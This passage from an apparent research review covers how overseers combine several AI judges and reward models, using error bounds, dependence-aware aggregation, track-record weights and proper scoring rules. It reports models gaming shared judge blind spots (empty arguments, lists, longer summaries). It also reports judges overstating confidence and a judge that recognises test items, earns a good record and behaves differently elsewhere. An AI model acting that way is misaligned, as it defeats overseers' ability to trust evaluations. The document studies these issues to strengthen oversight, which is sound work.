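An overseer can't determine the judges' shared error from their scores alone. If three judges all give an answer 3, its quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with every judge scoring it two points too high. The judges' stated confidence could also be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that raising an answer's quality by any amount and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. To separate quality from shared error, an overseer needs outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

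### How much a search can inflate the score

In best-of-K selection, the overseer takes the highest-scoring of K answers. Suppose the panel's errors have variance v and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve. The chance that one answer's error exceeds t is then at most exp(−t²/2v), and the chance that any of the K errors does is at most K times that. This limit drops below 1 only when t exceeds √(2v ln K). Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen answer's expected overstatement, its score minus its true quality, is at most

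√(2v ln K)

plus any offset that the judges apply to every answer to the question. The bound grows slowly, rising by only 41% when K goes from 100 to 10,000. The chosen answer's expected quality can fall short of the best available answer's by at most twice this amount.

The bound holds for any fixed weights, so it applies to the earlier panel in which A, B and C have independent errors with true standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2. These are the results for K = 100:

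| Rule | True error variance | Upper bound on overstatement | Overstatement in a simulated case | Quality of chosen answer in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest precision weights | 0.44 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Precision weights, C claims 0.5 | 1.83 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Follow C alone | 4.00 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The bounds are upper limits, not forecasts. The last two columns give averages, assuming that errors and quality both follow bell curves, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the 100 answers are independent. The best of the 100 would then have an average quality of 2.5.

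When C overclaims, the panel's reported variance is only 0.17, from which the overseer would calculate that the overstatement is at most 1.2. The actual overstatement averages 2.7, more than twice that bound.

No choice of weights reduces an error that all three judges share equally, because the weights add up to 1. A shared error with variance 1, independent of the judges' other errors, would raise the first three bounds to 3.6, 3.9 and 5.1.

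The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given the search's history. Training a model against the judges can break that condition, because it may push the model towards answers that the judges consistently overrate.

### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured these effects with five reward models from three families, using scores from a sixth model, from another family, as a stand-in for true quality. Two small language models wrote up to 32 answers per prompt. A panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using four reward models instead of one reduced how much the chosen answer was overrated, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

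A noisy stand-in for quality can distort such measurements because its mistakes enter every judge's estimated error equally, so they look like an error that the judges share. Two stand-ins with independent mistakes would solve this, but good ones are hard to find. For example, the rankings from two held-out models had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

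Afrin and Shihab avoided this difficulty in a second test by using 120 mathematics problems with known answers. They compared six ways of combining the five reward models, with 32 answers to each problem. For 44 problems, at least one of the answers was right. The plain average chose a right answer on 12 problems, the best single judge on nine, and three other rules (the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on error covariances) on 13 each. None of these differences from the plain average was statistically reliable. The language model solved only about 3% of problems on a single attempt, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for one rule.

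Averaged over all possible panels, five judges did better than one. They chose a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often, and the scores of their chosen answers were less inflated.

### Why the maximum-confidence rule is more exposed

Under the maximum-confidence rule, a search succeeds if it finds an answer about which one judge is confidently wrong. Suppose each of five judges approves one bad answer in 100, with more confidence than any other judge has in rejecting it, and rejects the rest. A search tries 100 bad answers:

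| Judges' mistakes | Chance that the most confident judge approves at least one | Chance that a majority approves at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 0.1% |
| Identical | 63% | 63% |

With independent mistakes, the rule turns five judges into five separate chances to fool the overseer. With identical mistakes, the majority loses its advantage.

The same weakness appears with scores. If five judges have independent errors of variance 1 and the overseer averages their scores, the bound at K = 100 is 1.4. That bound doesn't apply to a rule that can switch judges from one answer to the next, because the overseer may then rely on a score with any of 500 individual errors. The same argument gives a bound of 3.5 for such a rule.

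Choosing the judge with the smallest stated error also favours judges that understate their errors, even if none does so deliberately. Suppose the errors of five equally good judges have a true standard deviation of 1, and each judge estimates this figure honestly but is typically off by about 30%. The smallest of the five estimates will average about 0.7, so the overseer will usually follow a judge that understates its error, even though the estimates are about right on average.

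### Mistakes that every judge makes

Models trained from different random seeds can still make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from different seeds at each of three sizes, then turned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about answers optimised, through selection or training, to score well on one of them.

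Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. In one comparison, the largest of these reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, and an even larger reward model then scored the pick against an ordinary summary. The pick scored higher 90.0% of the time with a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

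But some flaws were common to every member of an ensemble, and even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did not prevent them. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Models trained to improve summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

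Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a language model into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. There, overseers may get no warning from either disagreement among the reward models or their individual confidence.

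The same problem later appeared with judges from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics. Its reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The judges were the Qwen model itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judges' confidence kept rising. The model had learned empty forms of argument that most of the judges accepted.

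In runs where the model alone judged its answers, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 1% of the judging prompts. This prevented most of the fall in accuracy late in the runs.

Judges can also share the error of rejecting good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so the experimenters raised the confidence needed for acceptance. One judge was 96% confident that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected the answer because the cut-off was above 98%.

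Judges from four laboratories shared this doubt about former states. A majority vote of five strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about these states' capitals in the training set. On new questions, the trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Yue and Vance found that models trained with individual strict judges still knew most of the capitals they refused to name. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem.

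### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. For J judges with equal error variances and an average correlation ρ between their errors, it is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

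Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 between judges from the same developer. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9, as did asking the judges to reason step by step. By the same formula, panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

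A confident group of similar judges should therefore count for less than its size suggests. Suppose three judges approve an answer with 90% confidence and two reject it with 85%. Adding their log-odds favours approval by 6.6 to 3.5. If the three are copies of one model and always agree, their approvals count as evidence from only one judge, and the total favours rejection by 3.5 to 2.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula makes them worth about 1.07 judges. Scaling their votes to match is only a rough correction, but the result still favours rejection.

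### Aggregators that model dependence

Two methods from 2026 estimate the dependence between judges from their outputs on many items, without known answers. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that scores reflect true quality, a few other influences that affect several judges (such as length or style), and some direct links between judges. The version for numerical scores works in three steps:

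1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores move together after allowing for the other judges.
2. Separate the result into a few links between particular judges and a few broad patterns that affect many judges.
3. Treat the strongest broad pattern as quality, and weight the judges by how closely they follow it.

The third step relies on an assumption that the scores alone can't justify. If length influences the judges more than quality does, the method may mistake length for quality. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right pattern.

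With panels of 11 to 20 small models, *CARE* had a lower error than every rival method on six sets of numerical ratings. Its largest reduction in error compared with a majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback. Compared with a plain average, it reduced error by up to 33%, on Yelp, and by a mean of 15% across the six sets.

One of *CARE*'s two versions was the most accurate method on five of six sets of yes-or-no labels and preferences. But the choice of version mattered. On one set of preferences, the version for numerical scores was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote and 69.5% for the other version.

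Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics for yes-or-no votes. With xⱼ equal to 1 if judge j approves and 0 if it rejects, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼxⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖxⱼxₖ)

where the second sum counts each pair of judges once. The number hⱼ reflects judge j's own tendency to approve and depends on whether the answer is acceptable. A positive Wⱼₖ means that judges j and k tend to approve together. If the links are the same for good and bad answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a cut-off that allow for the links. If they differ, agreement between two judges is itself evidence, and the best rule includes a term for each pair.

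In an invented example, judge 1 rejects an answer and judges 2 and 3 approve it. Combining the judges' true individual approval rates as if their votes were independent gives a 97% chance that the answer is acceptable. The correct probability is 4%, because judges 2 and 3 almost never approve the same acceptable answer.

Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model to the votes of ten judges on three tasks:

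| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same links for good and bad answers | Different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than those from reweighting the nine judges. The best stable reweighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. But the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which beat the nine-judge panel's majority vote on three of four datasets. The new method also needs many items to estimate the links. These results used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items.

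The fitted links show which judges form a bloc. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the strongest link on all three tasks. On summaries, the average link was 0.32 among Anthropic's models and 0.11 between models from different developers. On relevance, the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38, so an overseer can't assume that the same blocs will matter on every task.

There is less evidence that these methods withstand optimisation. Zhao and colleagues tested *CARE* on empty answers designed to fool judges. When the answer was just "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and *CARE* never did. When it was just "Solution", the rates were 56% and 37%. In Afrin and Shihab's search over 32 answers per problem, *CARE* chose a correct answer on 11 of the 120 problems, one fewer than the plain average. That panel had only five judges, so *CARE* had few scores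 to combine for each answer.

The dependence between judges can also change during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a language model's answers as reinforcement learning went on, even though they shared a tendency to score lists and long summaries highly. Judge weights fitted to ordinary answers may therefore no longer suit optimised ones.

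## Weighting judges by track record

An overseer can test judges on questions with known answers, without relying on how confident the judges are or how much they agree. With enough of these questions, the overseer can weight each judge by its results. Analysts who collect estimates from human experts have weighted those experts this way since the 1980s.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the best-known procedure, the classical model, for studies that need expert estimates because data are missing. Each expert answers the study's own questions and also calibration questions from the same field, whose true values the analyst can find out. For every quantity, the expert gives three figures, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, then of every 20 true values, about 1 will fall below the lowest figure,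 9 in each of the two middle intervals, and 1 above the highest figure.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how two scores combine into an expert's weight. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would miss the expected pattern by at least this much through chance. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. For N calibration questions,

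calibration = P(χ² > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the expected share, and rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers. χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information.

Suppose two experts answer 20 calibration questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ranges are typically these:

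| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the 5% to the 95% figure | 20 to 80 | 45 to 55 |
| True values in the four intervals | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 93% | 7% |

Expert B's ranges are one-sixth as wide as A's, so precision weighting would give B 36 times A's weight, or 97% of the total. But eight of the 20 true values fell outside B's ranges, when only two should have, so the classical model gives B 7%. If B's ranges had been just as narrow but had matched the true values as well as A's did, B would have received 89%.

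The calibration score also depends on the number of questions. With ten questions and the same proportions in each interval, the weights would be 51% for A and 49% for B, because ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck.

### Results on new questions

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reviews 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, the performance-weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones.

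Part of the benefit of combining experts doesn't depend on their track records. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of turning several experts' estimates into one prediction, using a plain average of the experts' medians as the baseline. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved predictions by 29%. Weighting the experts by performance instead raised the improvement to 58%.

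A fair test must set the weights on some calibration questions and check them on others. When analysts did this for the 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, down from 32 when the same questions served both purposes. On new questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. The methods were compared on the product of their informativeness and calibration scores, which is also the measure used to set the performance weights. An overseer who cares mainly about calibration might therefore prefer equal weights.

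Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Both Cooke's performance weights and equal weights did significantly better than following the best expert alone. But leaving out single questions puts performance weights at a disadvantage, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong improves that expert's record and so increases their influence on that question. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, discusses several attempts by other authors to split the questions into training and test sets. A small training set isn't enough to distinguish good experts from bad ones, while a large one leaves few questions for the test.

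### Recalibrating AI judges before pooling

AI judges can cheaply answer hundreds of questions with known answers, so an overseer can measure how accurate each judge is at different levels of stated confidence. The overseer fits a curve to each judge's results, then replaces each new confidence report with the accuracy the curve predicts before combining the judges. Unlike a fixed weight for each judge, this preserves any difference in accuracy between the judge's sure and unsure verdicts.

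Suppose, in the drug-dose case, that the judges' errors are independent and the two approving judges' confidences of 60% and 65% are calibrated, but the third judge has been right on only 70% of the verdicts it gave at 98%. The log-odds then sum to 0.41 + 0.62 − 0.85 = 0.18, which means a 54% chance that the answer is acceptable. The overseer should reject the answer only if the third judge has been right on more than 74% of such verdicts.

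When judges return verdicts without confidence, the overseer can calculate weights from their past successes. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives a judge that was right on c of n labelled items the weight

ln((c + 1) / (n − c + 1))

A judge with 90 right answers out of 100 gets a weight of 2.11, and one with 9 out of 10 gets 1.61. A judge with 10 out of 10 gets 2.40, whereas the ordinary log-odds formula would give it an infinite weight.

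Li used these weights to ask whether an overseer should keep every judge or only the most accurate ones. Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks, using half of the items to fit the weights and the other half to test them. When Li also fitted a final curve to the panel's combined probability, on all four benchmarks the full panel had a lower log loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) than the five best judges. The largest difference was on RewardBench 2, where the log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the five best judges.

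An overseer who knows how all the judges behave has good reason to keep the weak ones. An extra judge can't make the best possible prediction worse, because the overseer could always ignore it. Even a judge that is usually wrong is useful, because the overseer can give it a negative weight and so count its verdict as evidence for the opposite.

But Li's experimental result is doubtful. On JudgeBench, the final curve raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. A curve applied to one number can't separate a right majority from a wrong one with the same vote count. Most likely, nearly all the items had the same correct label, so the curve could be fitted to give that answer every time.

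Without the curve, however, keeping only the five best judges raised accuracy from 73.9% to 79.3% on JudgeBench and from 93.6% to 95.9% on RewardBench. A likely reason is that adding log-odds overcounts weak judges that make similar mistakes.

### Predicting reliability item by item

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that estimates each judge's reliability on each item, since a judge can be more reliable on some items than on others. Its panel of ten language models grades summaries and answers based on retrieved documents.

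The system works in three steps:

1. For each judge and each quality it grades, a classifier learns from human ratings when the judge's score will be close to the human one. It uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic.
2. For a new item, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability. Tuning on separate data determines how many it selects.
3. It averages their scores, weighting each by its predicted reliability. If judges with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give scores of 5 and 2, the result is 3.8.

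Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data and measured how closely each method's ranking of answers matched people's ratings. On whether answers stuck to their source documents, Jury-on-Demand had a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for fixed weights from a regression, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges.

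On whether answers were complete, fixed weights did no better than the plain average. These are the correlations on three datasets:

| Method | ALCE | ASQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Plain average of all judges | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Plain average of the best judges | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Regression weights | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Weights from past correlation with people | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

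The classifiers appear to have picked up real differences between items. All the judges did worse on long answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance dropped the most, and the system rarely selected it for those. The system still needs human ratings for training, and what it learned only partly carried over to subjects outside the training data.

### Estimating reliability without labels

Several methods estimate judges' reliability from their outputs alone. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic one in 1979. A common version starts with the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer and counts how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

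Agreement can reveal accuracy if the judges err independently. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts and each is equally accurate on good and bad answers. If judges i and j agree on a share aᵢⱼ of items and have accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ, then

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

If judges A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, doubling each proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, where p is the proportion of items A judges correctly. A is therefore right 90% of the time, assuming it is better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

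For comparisons between answers, Qian and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model with a separate number σₖ for each judge. In their method, called BT-sigma, the probability that judge k prefers answer i to answer j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

where s is an answer's estimated quality. A judge has a small σ if its probabilities change sharply with quality and fit a single ranking. Fitting all the numbers together reduces the influence of inconsistent judges. On summaries, BT-sigma raised the panel's correlation with human rankings from 0.494 to 0.505, about the same as the best single judge, which an overseer without labels could not have picked out.

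*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan et al., 2026) uses nearly the same formula to rank models from judges' verdicts. It multiplies the quality difference by each judge's sensitivity γₖ, which corresponds to 1/σₖ. In one panel, γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.51. With a quality difference of 1, the most sensitive judge would prefer the better model 97% of the time and the least sensitive 51%.

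With ten judges and 20 chatbots, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. In another test, with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. But both correlations in that test were measured against the weighted method's own ranking from the full data, which favoured weighting.

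*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses numerical ratings on small sets of items. It places every item on one quality scale and estimates how steeply each judge's ratings rise with quality. A judge's influence grows roughly with the square of that steepness. AGORA also estimates where on the scale each judge moves from one rating to the next, so a harsh judge's 3 can mean the same as a lenient judge's 4.

With a five-point scale, AGORA estimates five numbers per judge, while the Dawid-Skene method fills in a table of 25. With only 50 items, 86% of the cells in those tables had fewer than five observations in Ahn's test on summaries. Ahn compared the methods on 30 random panels of five judges, measuring correlation with human ratings on sets of 50 items:

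| Task | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| Chat replies | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Translations | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.442 |

The Dawid-Skene method did worse than a plain average on all three tasks, and AGORA's gains were small. With all 1,600 summaries and one fixed panel, the difference between Dawid-Skene and AGORA almost disappeared. They scored 0.555 and 0.556, against 0.521 for the plain average.

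### When consistency rewards a shared bias

Estimating accuracy from agreement rates fails badly when two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time. A agrees with each copy on 58% of items, and the copies always agree with each other. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and 58% for A, so the overseer would ignore the best judge.

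BT-sigma depends less on agreement, because a judge that disagrees with the rest can still get a large weight if its preferences are consistent. But a judge can be consistently wrong. For example, one that always prefers the longer summary will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

On summaries, BT-sigma's reliability estimates correlated at 0.90 with judges' freedom from such cycles and at 0.72 with their agreement with people. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, no method can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. Xu and colleagues likewise say that their sensitivity figure is relative to the model's learned ranking and does not measure correctness.

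AGORA has the same weakness because it infers its quality scale from patterns in the judges' ratings. In Ahn's tests, its weights correlated at 0.65 to 0.82 with judges' agreement with people across 14 models. AGORA can therefore help screen out poor judges, but the panels' ratings in those tests mostly followed quality. If length influenced the ratings more, AGORA, like *CARE*, could treat length as quality.

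### Few labels, changing judges and tasks nobody can grade

Even with correct labels, small samples give unreliable weights. A judge whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score between 69% and 91% on 50 items, so its log-odds weight could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 instead of the correct 1.39. If two judges' errors are independent, measuring a five-point difference in their accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 560 items. Starting with equal weights and adjusting them only as results accumulate reduces this problem.

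A longer record can be misleading if the judge has changed. Suppose a judge was right on 90 of its first 100 items, then an update lowers its accuracy to 60%. After 50 more items, its accuracy over the full record will still be about 80%. Its accuracy over the last 50 items will be about 60%, but with a standard error of seven points. An overseer can avoid this trade-off between recency and sample size by running each new version on the same labelled items, as long as the judge's developer has not trained on them.

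A judge's track record can also be a poor guide when the task changes. Li, Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether summaries were faithful to their sources, but among the worst at judging whether they were complete. This matters less the more closely the labelled items resemble those the judge will grade.

Weighting judges by track record is hardest on tasks where nobody can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, because the overseer has no record to use. Cooke's model has the same difficulty and relies on calibration questions from the expert's own field. An overseer of AI judges could plant known errors in difficult work, or wait for outcomes that later settle the question. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a judge that can recognise test items could earn a good record on them and then behave differently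 elsewhere. The same problem affects schemes that update weights after each scored report, which have to allow for strategic judges.

### Robust averages

An overseer without a usable track record for the judges can choose a rule that limits how far any one judge can distort the combined score. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. When an odd number of judges each give a single score, this is the middle score. If two judges give 4.0 and 4.2 and a software failure records the third judge's score as 0, the average is 2.7 and the median is 4.0.

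Such failures do happen. Across 13 judges, the software could not read an average of 0.6% of scores on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge's rate reached 33%. Acharya and colleagues also corrupted scores deliberately, setting each quality rating to the top or bottom of the scale in 30% of cases. With three judges, the geometric median's error was then about 19% lower than the average's. On uncorrupted scores, its error was typically about 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher.

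Corruption was far more common in that comparison than failures are on average in ordinary use. When the experimenters added unbiased random noise instead, the plain average did slightly better. The geometric median also gives no protection when most of the judges are wrong together.

The geometric median also gives too little weight to a lone dissenter. It effectively weights each judge by one over its distance from the centre, so the judge furthest from the others counts least. In the drug-dose case, the median of the three scores is 0.25, an approval, and the third judge could not change that however good its record was.

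### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Estimated weights often fail to beat equal ones, a problem forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. The fixed weights for judging completeness in the Jury-on-Demand experiments fit this pattern. The puzzle arises largely because equal weights are often close to the best ones, and estimating better weights introduces errors.

Take two judges with independent, unbiased errors, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance v. If the first judge gets weight w and the best weight is w*, the variance of the combined score is

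V(w) = V(w*) + (1 + v)(w − w*)²

Equal weights miss the best weight by w* − ½. Estimated weights beat them on average only if their typical error is smaller than that. If the errors follow bell curves, the overseer needs roughly this many labelled items:

| Second judge's variance | Best weight for the first | Variance with equal weights | Variance with best weights | Labelled items to break even |
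|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.545 | 119 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.625 | 0.60 | 23 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.25 | 0.80 | a handful |

Weighting the judges can bring a large gain from only a few labels when one judge is much worse than the others, but when the judges are similar, the overseer needs many labels to gain almost nothing. Each additional judge adds another weight to estimate, and allowing for correlated errors requires a further estimate for every pair of judges.

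Ahn's results follow the same pattern. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain average's correlation with human ratings of summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. Ahn also proposes a way to tell in advance whether weighting is likely to help. The overseer calculates each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's advantage over the plain average tended to be larger when this figure was higher. The calculation needs no labels, but it can't show whether a judge that differs from the rest is the worst on the panel or the only one that is right.

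## Scoring rules and wagers that make confidence costly

An overseer who learns how items turned out can use the results to weight the judges and to reward them for honest reports. Under a proper scoring rule, a judge that exaggerates its confidence lowers its expected score.

### What an exaggerated claim costs

Take judge C from the three-judge panel, whose errors have a true standard deviation of 2. Suppose the overseer later learns each answer's true quality, and therefore C's error e. If C claimed a standard deviation of s, its logarithmic score, leaving out a constant, is

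−ln s − e²/(2s²)

A smaller claim improves the first term but makes every error more expensive in the second. C's squared error averages 4, so its expected score is −ln s − 2/s²:

| C's claim | C's weight in the panel | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | −1.51 |
| 2 (true) | 11% | −1.19 |
| 1 | 33% | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 67% | −7.31 |

Claiming 0.5 still gets C two-thirds of the weight, but it costs 6.1 points. Claiming 4, which understates C's precision, costs only 0.3.

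The score makes honesty the best policy only if C gains nothing from the weight itself. Suppose C's payoff is its score plus v times its weight. Its best claim then satisfies

4 − s² = v × (2s²/(1 + 2s²))²

| Value of weight, v | C's best claim | C's weight | Actual variance of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 13% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 42% | 0.88 |

With v = 1 the exaggeration is harmless, but with v = 10 the panel does worse than it would with equal weights, which give a variance of 0.67. The overseer can multiply the score to make it worth more, which reduces the distortion but never removes it entirely. Multiplying by ten would bring C's claim back from 0.8 to 1.8.

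### Scores that decide future influence

The overseer can also weight judges by their past scores, so that a judge gains influence by scoring well. In the standard method, multiplicative weights, all judges start with equal weights. After each outcome, the overseer multiplies each judge's weight by 1 − η × its loss, where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and η sets how fast the weights change.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that such an update rewards honesty exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. Squared loss passes this test. A judge that believes an answer has probability b of being acceptable, and reports p, expects a multiplier of

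1 − ηb + ηp(2b − p)

which is highest at p = b. The result also holds for judges that collude to raise their total weight, because the total is highest when each member's own expected weight is highest. The absolute distance between report and outcome fails the test, as the earlier example of the expert who rounds 49% down to 0 showed.

But a judge's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and the proof covers only the weight before the overseer divides it by the total. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that this division can reward misreporting even under squared loss. In a version of the paper's example with ten judges and η = 0.5, one judge believes an answer has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and the other nine report 0%. The nine lose half their weight if the answer is acceptable and none if it isn't, so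 the same score gives the first judge a larger share when the answer is acceptable. The first judge maximises its expected share by reporting 62%, which is 12 percentage points above its true belief, though this raises the expected share only from 12.57% to 12.66%.

Their solution is to compare each judge with the panel. A judge's new share is

old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

where the average uses the current shares as weights. The new shares always add up to 1, so the overseer doesn't need to divide by anything. A judge's report affects its share only through its own loss, in a straight line, so under squared loss honesty is again the best policy.

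This method also keeps regret low. Regret is how much more total loss the overseer suffers than it would have by following the best single judge throughout. For K judges and T items it is at most

2√(T ln K)

With ten judges and 10,000 items, the limit is about 304, or 0.03 per item. Freeman and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of 267 American football games and found almost the same regret as with ordinary multiplicative weights. A third method, Hedge, did better than both but does not guarantee honesty. Every method was given the same forecasts, so the test could not measure how much misreporting would hurt the methods that give forecasters a reason to misreport.

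An overseer could reduce computation by consulting only one judge per item. Freeman and colleagues have a version of their method for this case that also guarantees honesty, but its limit on regret is much weaker. For the same ten judges and 10,000 items, the limit is 0.67 per item, more than the 0.25 lost by always reporting 50%. But in their tests, this version did only slightly worse than the standard method for this setting, which doesn't guarantee honesty.

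The honesty guarantee covers judges that care about their share in the next round. In examples with judges that plan further ahead, Freeman and colleagues found that lying could benefit a judge, but only by a negligible amount. A judge that wants a particular answer approved is a bigger problem. The low regret above requires a small η, about 0.015 for ten judges and 10,000 items, so even a completely wrong report made with 100% confidence reduces a judge's share by at most 1.5%. A judge with a good record could make many such reports before losing most of its share.

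### Staking influence on a prediction

A judge's share based on past scores is the same for every item, although the judge may be much more reliable on some items than others. In a wagering mechanism, each judge reports a probability and chooses how much to wager, so its weight can change from item to item. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a market. A client, such as a wind-power producer, posts a forecasting task, and sellers reply with forecasts and wagers. The market keeps no record of past performance, so the wagers alone determine the weights.

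The best-known payout rule is the weighted-score mechanism of Nicolas Lambert and colleagues. If judge i stakes wᵢ and earns a proper score sᵢ, its payout is

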